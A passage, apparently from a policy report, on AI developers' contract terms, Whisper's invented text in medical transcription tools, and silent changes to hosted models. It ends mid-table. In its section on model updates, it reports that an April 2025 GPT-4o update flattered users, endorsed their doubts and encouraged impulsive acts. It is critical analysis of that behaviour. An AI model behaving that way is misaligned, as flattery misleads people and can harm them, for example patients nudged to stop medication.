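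The exclusions narrow this protection. OpenAI's promise on outputs does not apply where the customer modified an output or used it "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. A company that builds software on OpenAI's models routinely does this. An arbitrator might read the words narrowly, but a deployer can't count on it. Anthropic's exclusion is more limited, because it removes protection only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. New models can also lack protection. Google's list covers only generally available versions of its models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not generally available in its first weeks.

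Microsoft asks the most of its customers. To keep their legal protection on Azure, they must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, turn on certain filters for text and code, test their own product for copied material, and keep a report of the results. If somebody sues, customers must give Microsoft the report. In return they get the protection, but no list of training sources. Berry (2025), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, expects few customers to meet the conditions.

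### Does the promise show that the data is clean?

Indemnities cover some of the buyer's costs, but the stronger argument for them is that they can signal quality. Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper on unraveling also treats warranties as signals of this kind. A seller whose product rarely fails can afford to promise to pay for failures, but the same promise is too expensive for a seller of shoddy goods, so buyers can judge quality from the warranty without inspecting the product.

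Suppose a careful developer expects one customer in 100 to face a copyright claim costing $500,000, and a careless one expects 20 in 100. Promising to cover these claims would cost the careful developer $5,000 per customer on average and the careless one $100,000. If customers will pay $20,000 extra for the protection, only the careful developer can afford to offer it. A deployer offered the protection would then know that the training data carried fairly little copyright risk, without seeing a list of sources.

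Anthropic's offer of legal protection failed as a signal of how it had sourced its data. When it made the offer near the end of 2023, it held more than seven million pirated copies of books. Other large providers made similar promises, so a buyer couldn't have used Anthropic's to tell which of them held pirated books.

The reason is probably that the promise cost developers so little. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that copyright suits over generative AI had generally targeted the companies that owned the systems, not the people using them, and the plaintiffs in Bartz also sued the system's owner. If 20 in 100,000 of the careless developer's customers face a claim, and one in 100,000 of the careful developer's, the promise costs the careless developer $100 a customer and the careful one $5. Both will offer it for $20,000, or include it for nothing to win a contract. The careless developer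 may still lose a fortune in suits against itself, but the promise to its customers doesn't change that.

An indemnity of this kind works as insurance, so buyers who have one have less reason to ask about the training data. The terms may even give them a reason not to ask. OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer "knew or should have known" that an output was infringing or likely to infringe, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion. Both exclusions concern particular outputs or uses, so knowing in general that a training set contains pirated novels probably would not trigger them, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer that the client not read a list of sources.

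### Errors, caps and empty pockets

None of these promises covers a wrong answer. If a model turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain" and a patient is harmed, no copyright owner is involved, so the clinic's software company has to rely on the rest of the contract. Anthropic provides its service "as is", disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, and makes the customer responsible for deciding where a person should check them. Outside the indemnity, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. If the software company pays $20,000 a year and the patient wins $2 million, the company could recover at most one per cent of that from Anthropic, and only by showing that Anthropic had broken an obligation.

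The copyright indemnity doesn't cover bias either. If a speech model does badly with Glaswegian accents, the indemnity doesn't pay for the faulty notes, because they don't infringe anyone's copyright. The clinic also can't learn from the indemnity that it should expect those faults.

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack's article for a Stanford legal technology centre, gives counts of what AI vendors agree to. The data comes from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

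| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only 33 per cent of the AI vendors offered an indemnity against intellectual property claims, so the large developers' promises are not typical. Mack doesn't state how many AI contracts were in the sample, so small differences, such as 88 versus 81, may mean little. The gap on documentation is wider. Vendors argue that outputs vary too much for a firm warranty. That is reasonable if the documentation promises a particular answer, but not if it states how often the model failed a test.

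OpenAI is among those that give this warranty, at least in the May 2025 version of its agreement. The warranty makes OpenAI's documents more valuable to a deployer because each factual statement in them becomes a promise. For the same reason, it gives OpenAI's lawyers a motive to keep the documents short.

The counts don't show how often vendors vouch for the source of their data. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves clauses on training data and model transparency out of its scores because market practice is not settled enough to provide a benchmark.

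Makers of smaller products often shift risk onto their users instead. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms of AI coding tools, found that Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them for various losses. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit (2026) analysed six generative AI services from a European consumer's point of view. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality, even for paying users, and made users solely responsible for outputs without telling them how the model worked.

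An indemnity also protects a deployer only if the developer can afford to honour it. American law allows up to $150,000 in damages for each work that someone wilfully infringes. For the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement, the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion, or 48 times what Anthropic agreed to pay, though no court was likely to award that much. A flaw in one training set can affect every customer at once, so the developer would have to defend them all while its own survival was at risk. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also allows it to end the contract and refund any unused prepayment if a service is likely to attract an infringement claim and OpenAI can't license or replace it. The deployer's product would then have no model to run on.

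Anthropic's promise protects its direct customer, the software company, and OpenAI's agreement rules out any rights for third parties. The clinic therefore depends on whatever the software company promises, and a company with six employees and little money can't afford to cover anyone's losses from a major copyright suit.

### Why developers keep their sources to themselves

A developer that publishes its training sources takes on legal costs that added revenue from customers may not cover. If Anthropic had listed its pirate libraries in 2023, it would have given authors the evidence for a lawsuit. If the list had raised the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by ten percentage points, the expected cost would have been $150 million. Even by 2025, customers were paying Anthropic only a little over a billion dollars a year. Publishing the list would have been worthwhile only if buyers cared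 a great deal about it.

Buyers can't tell from a developer's silence about its training data whether it used pirated material or just has cautious lawyers. If only developers with something to hide feared lawsuits, those with licensed data could publish their sources, and buyers could draw conclusions about the rest. IBM, which names its data suppliers, fits this pattern. Most developers, though, also train on text from the open web, which they defend as fair use. Alsup's ruling helps them, but it's one judge's decision, and even a developer that expects to win would rather not pay for a trial. Publishing a list of websites invites lawsuits whether or not the developer did anything wrong.

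Disclosing training data could also harm developers by revealing trade secrets. According to the District Court, Anthropic's engineers tested more, fewer and different books to find the best mix for each model. A rival that got the resulting mix for free would save the expense of those experiments, and developers would have less reason to run them.

Rivals and plaintiffs want different facts, though. A rival would like to know how much of the data is fiction, computer code or medical text. An author's lawyer has little use for that and wants to know whether the developer bought, licensed or pirated the books, which wouldn't help a rival build a better model. So trade secrecy is a poor reason for refusing to tell a deployer how the developer acquired its data. Fear of lawsuits explains the refusal better but justifies it less. The $1.5 billion was a cost to Anthropic, but most of it is going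 to authors and publishers whose books the company took, and society loses nothing when a disclosure helps them collect.

A contract could solve part of the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers to seek an indemnity and warranties about where training data came from. In such a warranty, the developer states as a fact that it acquired its data lawfully, but it does not have to reveal which data it used. Anthropic could not have truthfully given that warranty in 2023. A buyer who asked several developers for one would learn something from a refusal if at least one of them agreed.

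The same guide tells buyers to keep a copy of the provider's published training summary, which European law now requires of many developers, and to check it again whenever the model changes. But its advice is ahead of common practice. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract software company Thoughtriver, lists disclosure and audit rights as becoming standard, but accuracy warranties and indemnities for training data as still disputed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms both disclaim any warranty of non-infringement, so a deployer that wants a promise about the data has to be an important enough customer to negotiate one.

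## Whisper in hospitals: a known fault disclosed without a rate

Under standard contracts, the deployer bears the losses from a wrong transcript, so a clinic needs to know about a speech model's errors before it buys. OpenAI warned that Whisper, its open-weight speech recognition model, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. Software companies still built medical products on it, and hospitals bought them.

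### What the model card says

OpenAI released the first Whisper models in September 2022 and a version called large-v3 in November 2023, according to Mintlify's *Model card*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation. The card for large-v3, Hugging Face's *Whisper*, repeats parts of OpenAI's original. It warns that transcripts "may include texts that are not actually spoken in the audio input". It recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges users to test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

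Few model cards on the Hub disclose this much. But the card gives no rate for invented text, although it reports that large-v3 makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer errors than its predecessor. A software company could learn from it that the fault existed, but not how often to expect it.

The advice on high-risk uses is also open to interpretation. The warning seems to cover medical notes, since doctors rely on them when they decide on treatment, but a company could argue that the doctor makes the decision and the software only saves typing. OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses, but *openai-whisper-large*, an entry in Microsoft's cloud catalogue last updated in April 2025, only advises using Whisper "with caution in high-risk domains".

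### Why Whisper writes words into silence

The first half of Whisper turns a stretch of sound into numbers. The second half writes the transcript one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece to fit both those numbers and the text it has already written. Clear speech largely determines the choice, but a pause provides little information, so the model relies on which words usually follow which. One invented word then makes a plausible second word more likely, and the result is a fluent sentence that doesn't look like a transcription error.

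OpenAI gives roughly this explanation in the card as a hypothesis. Whisper's training data probably contributed, because OpenAI trained the early versions on 680,000 hours of recordings whose transcripts varied in quality. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the invented text often resembles subtitles, which suggests that Whisper learned some of it from captions that didn't match the audio.

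Consultations have many pauses, such as when a doctor types or listens to a patient's chest. A company that knows about the fault can cut silent stretches from a recording before Whisper processes it, so the warning was useful even without a rate. But cutting too much could lose a patient's quiet answer, and the company can't easily decide how much to cut without knowing how often Whisper invents text.

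### One clip in 70, or most transcripts?

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside measurement. The researchers took 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran every clip through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. Invented text usually differed from one run to the next, so they looked for clips where the two transcripts disagreed and contained extra words, and checked those by hand.

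The researchers found inventions in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. Of the 312 faulty transcripts, 38 per cent contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. They did not design these categories for medical notes, where even an invented normal test result could mislead a doctor.

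Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused more. It did so in 1.7 per cent of clips from speakers with aphasia, which were 41 per cent non-speech on average, and in 1.2 per cent of clips from other speakers, which were 15 per cent non-speech. A stroke clinic would therefore need a different figure for invented text than a sports clinic would.

The rate also changed over time. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12 of them, probably because OpenAI had updated it in late November.

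Less formal counts are much higher. Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers for *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Associated Press, 26 October 2024). One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected, an engineer in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another developer in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These counts are recollections without a published method, and Schellmann was also one of the researchers behind *Careless Whisper*.

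Still, the counts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a public meeting lasts far longer than ten seconds. Even a 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second clips. If each clip independently has a 1.4 per cent chance of an invention, the chance of at least one in the consultation is 1 − 0.986⁹⁰, or about 72 per cent. Counting only the 12 clips that still failed in December 2023 lowers the chance to 0.09 per cent per clip and about 8 per cent per consultation. The 8 per cent estimate is too low, because the researchers also found one new invention when they retested a random sample of 250 clips.

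A clinic that writes 200 notes a day would get 144 faulty transcripts on the first assumption and 16 on the second. These figures are not forecasts, because they are based on interviews about Cinderella rather than medical consultations. But a deployer could not tell from the card which figure was more realistic, or whether the true number was far below both.

### From OpenAI to the consulting room

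Nabla, which has offices in France and the United States, sells software that transcribes medical consultations and drafts the notes. At the time of the Associated Press investigation, over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used it, including the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles.

Nabla had the same public warning as everyone else, and it also ran its own tests of Whisper. Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) disclosed that the company was building on Whisper. In its English tests, Whisper got 11.4 per cent of everyday words wrong and missed 26.7 per cent of medical terms. Nabla's retrained version cut these figures to 10.2 and 19.6 per cent. The article does not mention invented text.

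Its measure for medical terms could not have detected any. Nabla calculated it as

error rate = 1 − (medical terms transcribed correctly ÷ medical terms spoken)

If a doctor mentions two drugs and the transcript lists both plus a third that nobody mentioned, the error rate is 1 − 2/2, or zero. The test also used short sentences dictated by Nabla's employees, which probably left few long pauses where Whisper could insert invented text. Nabla was a capable deployer and followed OpenAI's advice to test the model, but the results it published would not have shown the fault disclosed in the model card.

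What Nabla told hospitals in private is unknown, but two hospitals have described what they looked for. *Beating Burnout* (Tucker, Engle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a four-week pilot with 31 doctors at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The average burnout score fell by 47 per cent, and the share of notes that doctors signed the same day rose from 82 to 89 per cent. The report gives no measure of accuracy and mentions neither Whisper nor invented text.

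The hospital discovered that the software performed poorly when families mixed English and Spanish. Doctors can see that kind of fault as soon as they read the note, but they have a harder time spotting a plausible sentence reporting something the patient never said.

Andrew Lundquist, the chief medical officer at Mankato, tried most of the products on the market. He told Benoit (2024), in *From discovery to organization-wide deployment*, that a key point in Nabla's favour was how readily clinicians adopted it. An earlier pilot of another product had cost a lot of money and ended with one person willing to use it. He advised other buyers to "Be ok with something that isn't perfect" and to monitor the tool as they would a student. Lundquist may have asked more than the interview shows, since Benoit works for Nabla, which had no reason to publish awkward questions.

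The Los Angeles doctors got a demonstration, written tips, daily office hours and in-person help from Nabla's staff. They also had to review and edit each note. That requirement is sound, but a doctor told only to check the note will probably look for misheard words and might not think to look for whole sentences that nobody said.

### Nabla's reply, and the missing recordings

Two days after the Associated Press story, Nabla (2024) responded that Whisper's "well-documented limitations" were why it had spent three years and $5 million collecting 7,000 hours of medical conversations and training its own model on them. A second system splits each draft note into individual facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient's record.

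This second check should catch facts that the note-writing model makes up. It would probably miss those the speech model makes up, because they are already in the transcript when the check begins. Nabla therefore depends on its retrained speech model to keep them out.

On 30 October, Nabla (2024) reported that it had run that model on Koenecke and colleagues' 187 clips and that its reviewers had found no inventions. This is decent evidence that retraining had removed the known failures, but weaker evidence that it had removed unknown ones. Koenecke and colleagues had picked the clips because Whisper failed on them, and they found no comparable inventions either when they ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. Even if the clips had been a random sample, zero failures in 187 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6 per cent, which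 is higher than the rate they found for Whisper.

Nabla erases its recordings of consultations, so nobody could easily check how well it performed in them. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann. Nabla replied that storing every consultation by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians can save a particular recording if their employer allows it and the patient consents.

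Nabla has a point, since few patients would want a company to keep recordings of all their appointments. But a small random sample, kept with consent and compared with the notes, would be enough to estimate a rate. Instead Nabla relied on feedback, and said that in 9 million consultations "hallucination has never been reported as a significant issue". Doctors review the notes while they still remember the visit, so they would surely report a sentence thanking viewers for watching, but they are less likely to notice an invented denial of chest pain.

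In December Nabla published more figures in *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* (2024). Its speech model got 11.8 per cent of words wrong, against 16.7 per cent for Whisper large-v3, and captured 97.1 per cent of medical terms, against 91.1. The medical-term figure still ignores invented terms. The word error rate counts them but doesn't separate them from ordinary errors, and ten invented words in a 1,500-word consultation raise it by only 0.7 percentage points. Nabla explains in the paper how it tests its notes for invented facts, but not how often it finds any. It thus gave hospitals much the same information that OpenAI had given it, with figures for the strengths but only a description of the fault.

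### Did the market work?

There is a reasonable case that market demand worked here. OpenAI published the warning, and the company best placed to act on it spent $5 million doing so. A hospital doesn't need to study Whisper itself if its supplier has dealt with the problem. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a bulletin from a security organisation for the health sector, also cautioned against assuming that Nabla's product shared Whisper's fault, because companies can adapt such models extensively.

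But a hospital that relies on Nabla to handle Whisper needs a failure rate for Nabla's product, and Nabla published none. Demand also seems unlikely to have produced OpenAI's warning. OpenAI gave Whisper away, and the model card lists AI researchers as the main intended users, so OpenAI would not have lost sales by omitting the warning. A general warning also helps a developer deflect blame if someone uses the model in a hospital and a patient is harmed.

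Koenecke and colleagues presented their study at a conference in June 2024, but Nabla did not publish the result of its test on the 187 clips until October, four days after the Associated Press story. Perhaps the story had led worried hospitals to call Nabla. If so, demand did bring out a new fact, but only after journalists had told customers what to ask about.

The warning was available to hospitals as well as to the first buyer, because the card stayed public and Nabla had named Whisper in 2023. But neither hospital's account suggests that it looked for the warning or took the missing rate as a bad sign. In the theory of unraveling, buyers' suspicion of missing information forces a seller to publish it.

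Some users asked OpenAI directly. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* cites a question on Whisper's discussion board about whether the next model would reduce large-v3's "significant amount of hallucinations". Nobody had answered when the article appeared, though the question was at most a few days old.

### Rates from outsiders, and a ratio from OpenAI

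Researchers have since tested Whisper on recordings that contain no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used noises and natural sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* cites a 2025 finding that large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report 86.9 per cent for the same model on a different set.

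The gap suggests that Whisper has no single rate, because the rate depends heavily on the sounds. OpenAI could cite this in its defence, but it is a reason to publish several rates, each with its test conditions, as outsiders with far smaller budgets have done.

Researchers have also reduced the fault. Aparin and colleagues cut the rate they measured from 86.9 per cent to 27.3 per cent by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 per cent with no such loss. Open weights made this work possible, but a clinic benefits only if its supplier adopts one of the fixes.

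Old versions also stay in use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which tested Whisper models on 1,810 clips without speech, describes Whisper as still the system that people actually run. It adds that other developers have trained models on Whisper's transcripts, so Whisper's faults can spread to products with other names.

OpenAI now sells newer speech models and publishes a guide for switching, *Migrating from Whisper to gpt-transcribe*. OpenAI said that a model from December 2025 produced about 90 per cent fewer hallucinations than Whisper's second version in an internal test with background noise and silence. Demand probably helped here, because OpenAI evidently expects paying customers to care about invented text. But OpenAI must have counted both models' hallucinations to calculate that reduction, and it gave customers only the percentage. The reduction could mean a drop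 from 40 hallucinations per 100 clips to about four, or from five per 100 clips to one per 200.

Evidence on finished products is more reassuring about Nabla than the Associated Press story. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, to a rival Microsoft product, or to neither, from November 2024 to January 2025. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors reported that notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety incident. Doctors can report only the errors they notice, but they would probably have noticed frequent, glaring inventions.

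### How Ontario weighed accuracy

A failure rate helps only if buyers act on it, and a large public purchase in Canada suggests they may not. In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, set up a list of approved AI note-takers, or "AI scribes". It gave all the bidders the same two simulated consultations, and medical evaluators examined the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the results for the 20 sellers that won approval.

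Nine of the 20 products invented information. The inventions included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed this. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Each product produced two notes, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained an invention, or roughly 23 to 45 per cent. These are not failure rates for Whisper, because the audit doesn't identify the speech models involved and the software that turns transcripts into notes can also invent things.

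Supply Ontario then scored each bid out of 530.

| What the bidder was scored on | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% |
| Security | 93 | 18% |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 10% |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 5% |
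| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% |

A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy. The approved sellers averaged 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, so the average seller would have won approval even with zero points for accuracy. The test may also have overstated their accuracy. Sellers produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and submitting the best result.

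Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the findings were "not news". He said the industry had known about hallucinations for years, newer products were better, and every serious deployer assumed that clinicians would review the notes. A working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the results apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025, and concluded that buyers need to test regularly. Falk's point about review is fair, but if the industry knew about the fault, it is odd that the purchaser gave only 20 points for accuracy and 53 for accepting the standard contract unchanged.

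In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use AI scribes wrote that the agency's reliance on sellers' unverified statements mattered more than the hallucinations. For example, the agency asked sellers to describe their precautions against bias but not to show any test results.

Supply Ontario has agreed to require bias test results in future, set minimum scores for AI purchases and consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria together were appropriate. England's health service has been stricter. In April 2025 it told hospitals and doctors to use only products registered as medical devices, and it requires sellers to meet clinical standards for accuracy.

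Ontario's doctors can choose any product, whether or not it is on the approved list. OntarioMD, which helped run the tests, gave them guidelines on checking notes by hand. The audit does not mention any step to tell doctors which nine products had invented information.

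## When a hosted model changes after deployers have built on it

Most deployers of large models use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so the developer can change the model after deployers have tested it. In late 2023, an update probably made OpenAI's hosted Whisper invent less text, but a company that had designed its checks around the old behaviour could easily have missed the change.

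Market demand should be most likely to make developers share information when a hosted model changes. Deployers use hosted models every day, so they notice many changes themselves. They can complain in public, and many can switch to another developer's model without replacing the rest of their software. Announcing that a model will change next month also reveals little that rivals or plaintiffs could use.

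### Names that move and names that stay

A deployer's software specifies a model by name. Some names are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer version without any change to the deployer's code. Others refer to one fixed version, usually by its date. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company moved its aliases "typically within a week of the new release", and recommended fixed versions for finished products. An alias gives the deployer improvements without any work, but a fixed version keeps the deployer's test results valid for longer.

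Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has given each new model a fixed name, even though the names no longer include a date. In *Model IDs and versioning*, the company promises not to change the weights (the trained parameters) or configuration behind a name. OpenAI still offers both fixed names and names that it can switch to a newer version of a model.

A dated model name may not guarantee a fixed version. In May 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 6 May and redirected the name of the 25 March preview to it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* presented this as a convenience, since "no action is required to use the improved model". Angry customers complained in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One reported that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. Another went back to OpenAI's o3, and a consultant stopped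 recommending Gemini to clients. One user disagreed, pointing out that previews were never meant to be stable, and Google's documentation did warn that they could change without notice.

So customers left, or said they did, whereas nobody reported customers leaving when Google launched the same model without a safety document. According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days. But it seems to have kept redirecting previews, because a reply in a later thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, confirmed that Google had redirected the 6 May preview too.

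Some developers worked out which model they were getting. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, sent the same prompts under both names, and compared the outputs and the probabilities the model gave to each word. They reported in the forum thread that Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, still ran the original March version. Deployers can no longer run this check on some newer models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return word probabilities, and Anthropic's latest API version rejects any temperature setting.

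### What changed in GPT-4 in three months

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions of each model at the time, so a deployer could have kept using the March one. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
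|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions, through a standard search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Critics objected that some of these shifts reflected the format of the answers and not the model's ability, and the code results support them. The June version put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the testing site tried to run the marks as part of the program. With the marks removed, the June version did better than the March version. In the search program, format hurt the March version instead, because it sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the program couldn't read.

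The fall in the score on prime numbers is also little evidence of a change in arithmetic ability. The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50 per cent when half the numbers are composite. It had largely stopped working through the problem step by step, although the prompt asked it to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. The March version scored only 59.6 per cent when the prompt didn't ask for steps.

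This criticism matters to anyone asking whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but much less to a deployer. Software that ran the June version's code unedited would have failed nine times in ten. A programmer who knows the marks are there can easily strip them out, and the developer could tell programmers about them with one sentence in a release note.

An average can hide changes too. On the medical questions the score fell by only about four points, but 12.2 per cent of the answers changed, some to right answers and some to wrong ones. So on between four and eight of every 100 questions, the March version must have been right and the June version wrong. A company that makes software for clinics would want to know which questions those were.

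*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. This was probably partly because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained on, and users tend to reward agreeable answers.

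Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The standard tests looked good, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' concerns when it decided to launch.

This is awkward for the market claim, because customers' ratings helped create the fault and their approval in the trial outweighed the doubts of the people who had noticed something wrong. Wider use then exposed the fault quickly. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching feedback and other signals, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

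OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It conceded that its release notes had said too little, and it promised to announce even subtle ChatGPT updates from then on and to explain known limitations.

OpenAI's account of the flattering update covers ChatGPT but not the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. A deployer using that alias may therefore have had the flattering version for a few days, while one using a dated version of GPT-4o should not have. If the first deployer ran a service that answers patients' messages, a patient who wrote that she was thinking of stopping her tablets might have been encouraged to stop.

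OpenAI promised to explain model changes only for ChatGPT, so it isn't breaking its word by not giving API deployers useful explanations. Its *Changelog* records updates to a successor alias, chat-latest, on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Each entry recommends other models for finished products and links to a further page, but none describes how the new version behaves differently, so a deployer can't tell from the entries what to retest.

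According to The Decoder, OpenAI explained its vague notes by saying it lacked good research methods for tracking and communicating subtle changes. If so, it resembles the sellers in Ronald Dye's model who disclose nothing because they have no evidence. But OpenAI also said after the rollback that it was adding tests for flattery to its launch process, so it should now have figures to share on at least that trait.

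### Three faults behind unchanged names

A fixed version protects a deployer only from changes to the model itself. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse while the models and their names stayed the same. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or reversed | What users got |
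|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September, with the rollout to Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud complete by 16 September | poorer answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | 2 September | stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a fault in how servers picked the next word | 25–26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | badly chosen words |

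The first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

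A deployer would have had the same difficulty. Suppose a company sends 200 requests a day to Sonnet 4 and normally gets four bad answers. If 0.8 per cent of its requests were misrouted and every one of those produced a bad answer, it would get one or two more a day. But chance alone makes the daily count vary between two and six on about four days in five, so the company would need to check every answer for a week or more before it had much reason to suspect a problem.

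After users complained, Anthropic looked for the cause and posted notices on its status page in September. In one of them, *Model output quality* (2025), posted on 12 September, it said it had identified the causes. It published the full account on 17 September, giving customers the dates, the models affected and, for the first fault, the share of requests affected. That is more than OpenAI has published about how often Whisper invents text. Nothing in the account suggests that a court or regulator had asked for any of it. Of the disclosures examined so far, this one comes closest to what the market claim predicts.

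Anthropic's report still arrived six weeks after the first fault began. A company could use the dates in it to decide which old outputs to recheck, but its customers might already have acted on those outputs. Anthropic gave no rate for the second and third faults.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three similar changes in 2026, which affected Claude Code and a toolkit that other companies use to build agents, but not the API. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to save time and explained this in a message inside the product. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, a change meant to improve efficiency went wrong and made Claude discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic fixed the problem on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the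 model to write less. It withdrew the instruction four days later, when broader tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one of them.

Customers got their way on the first change because they knew about it and could say what they preferred. With the other two, they could only report that something seemed wrong. Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits as an apology and promised to run a broad set of tests before every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

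OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and reported three days later, in the *Changelog*, that it had fixed a fault that weakened their understanding of images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. The entry has no figure for how much worse the models had been, so a company that had tested and rejected one of them before the fix would have to retest it to find out whether the fault had affected its decision.

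### Notice before a model disappears

Developers also retire old models, after which deployers' requests to them fail. Customers cannot overlook this kind of change, and developers announce it most reliably. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, though previews may get only two weeks. It may give less notice if safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and gives a date before which it will not retire each current model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5.

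| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Days of notice |
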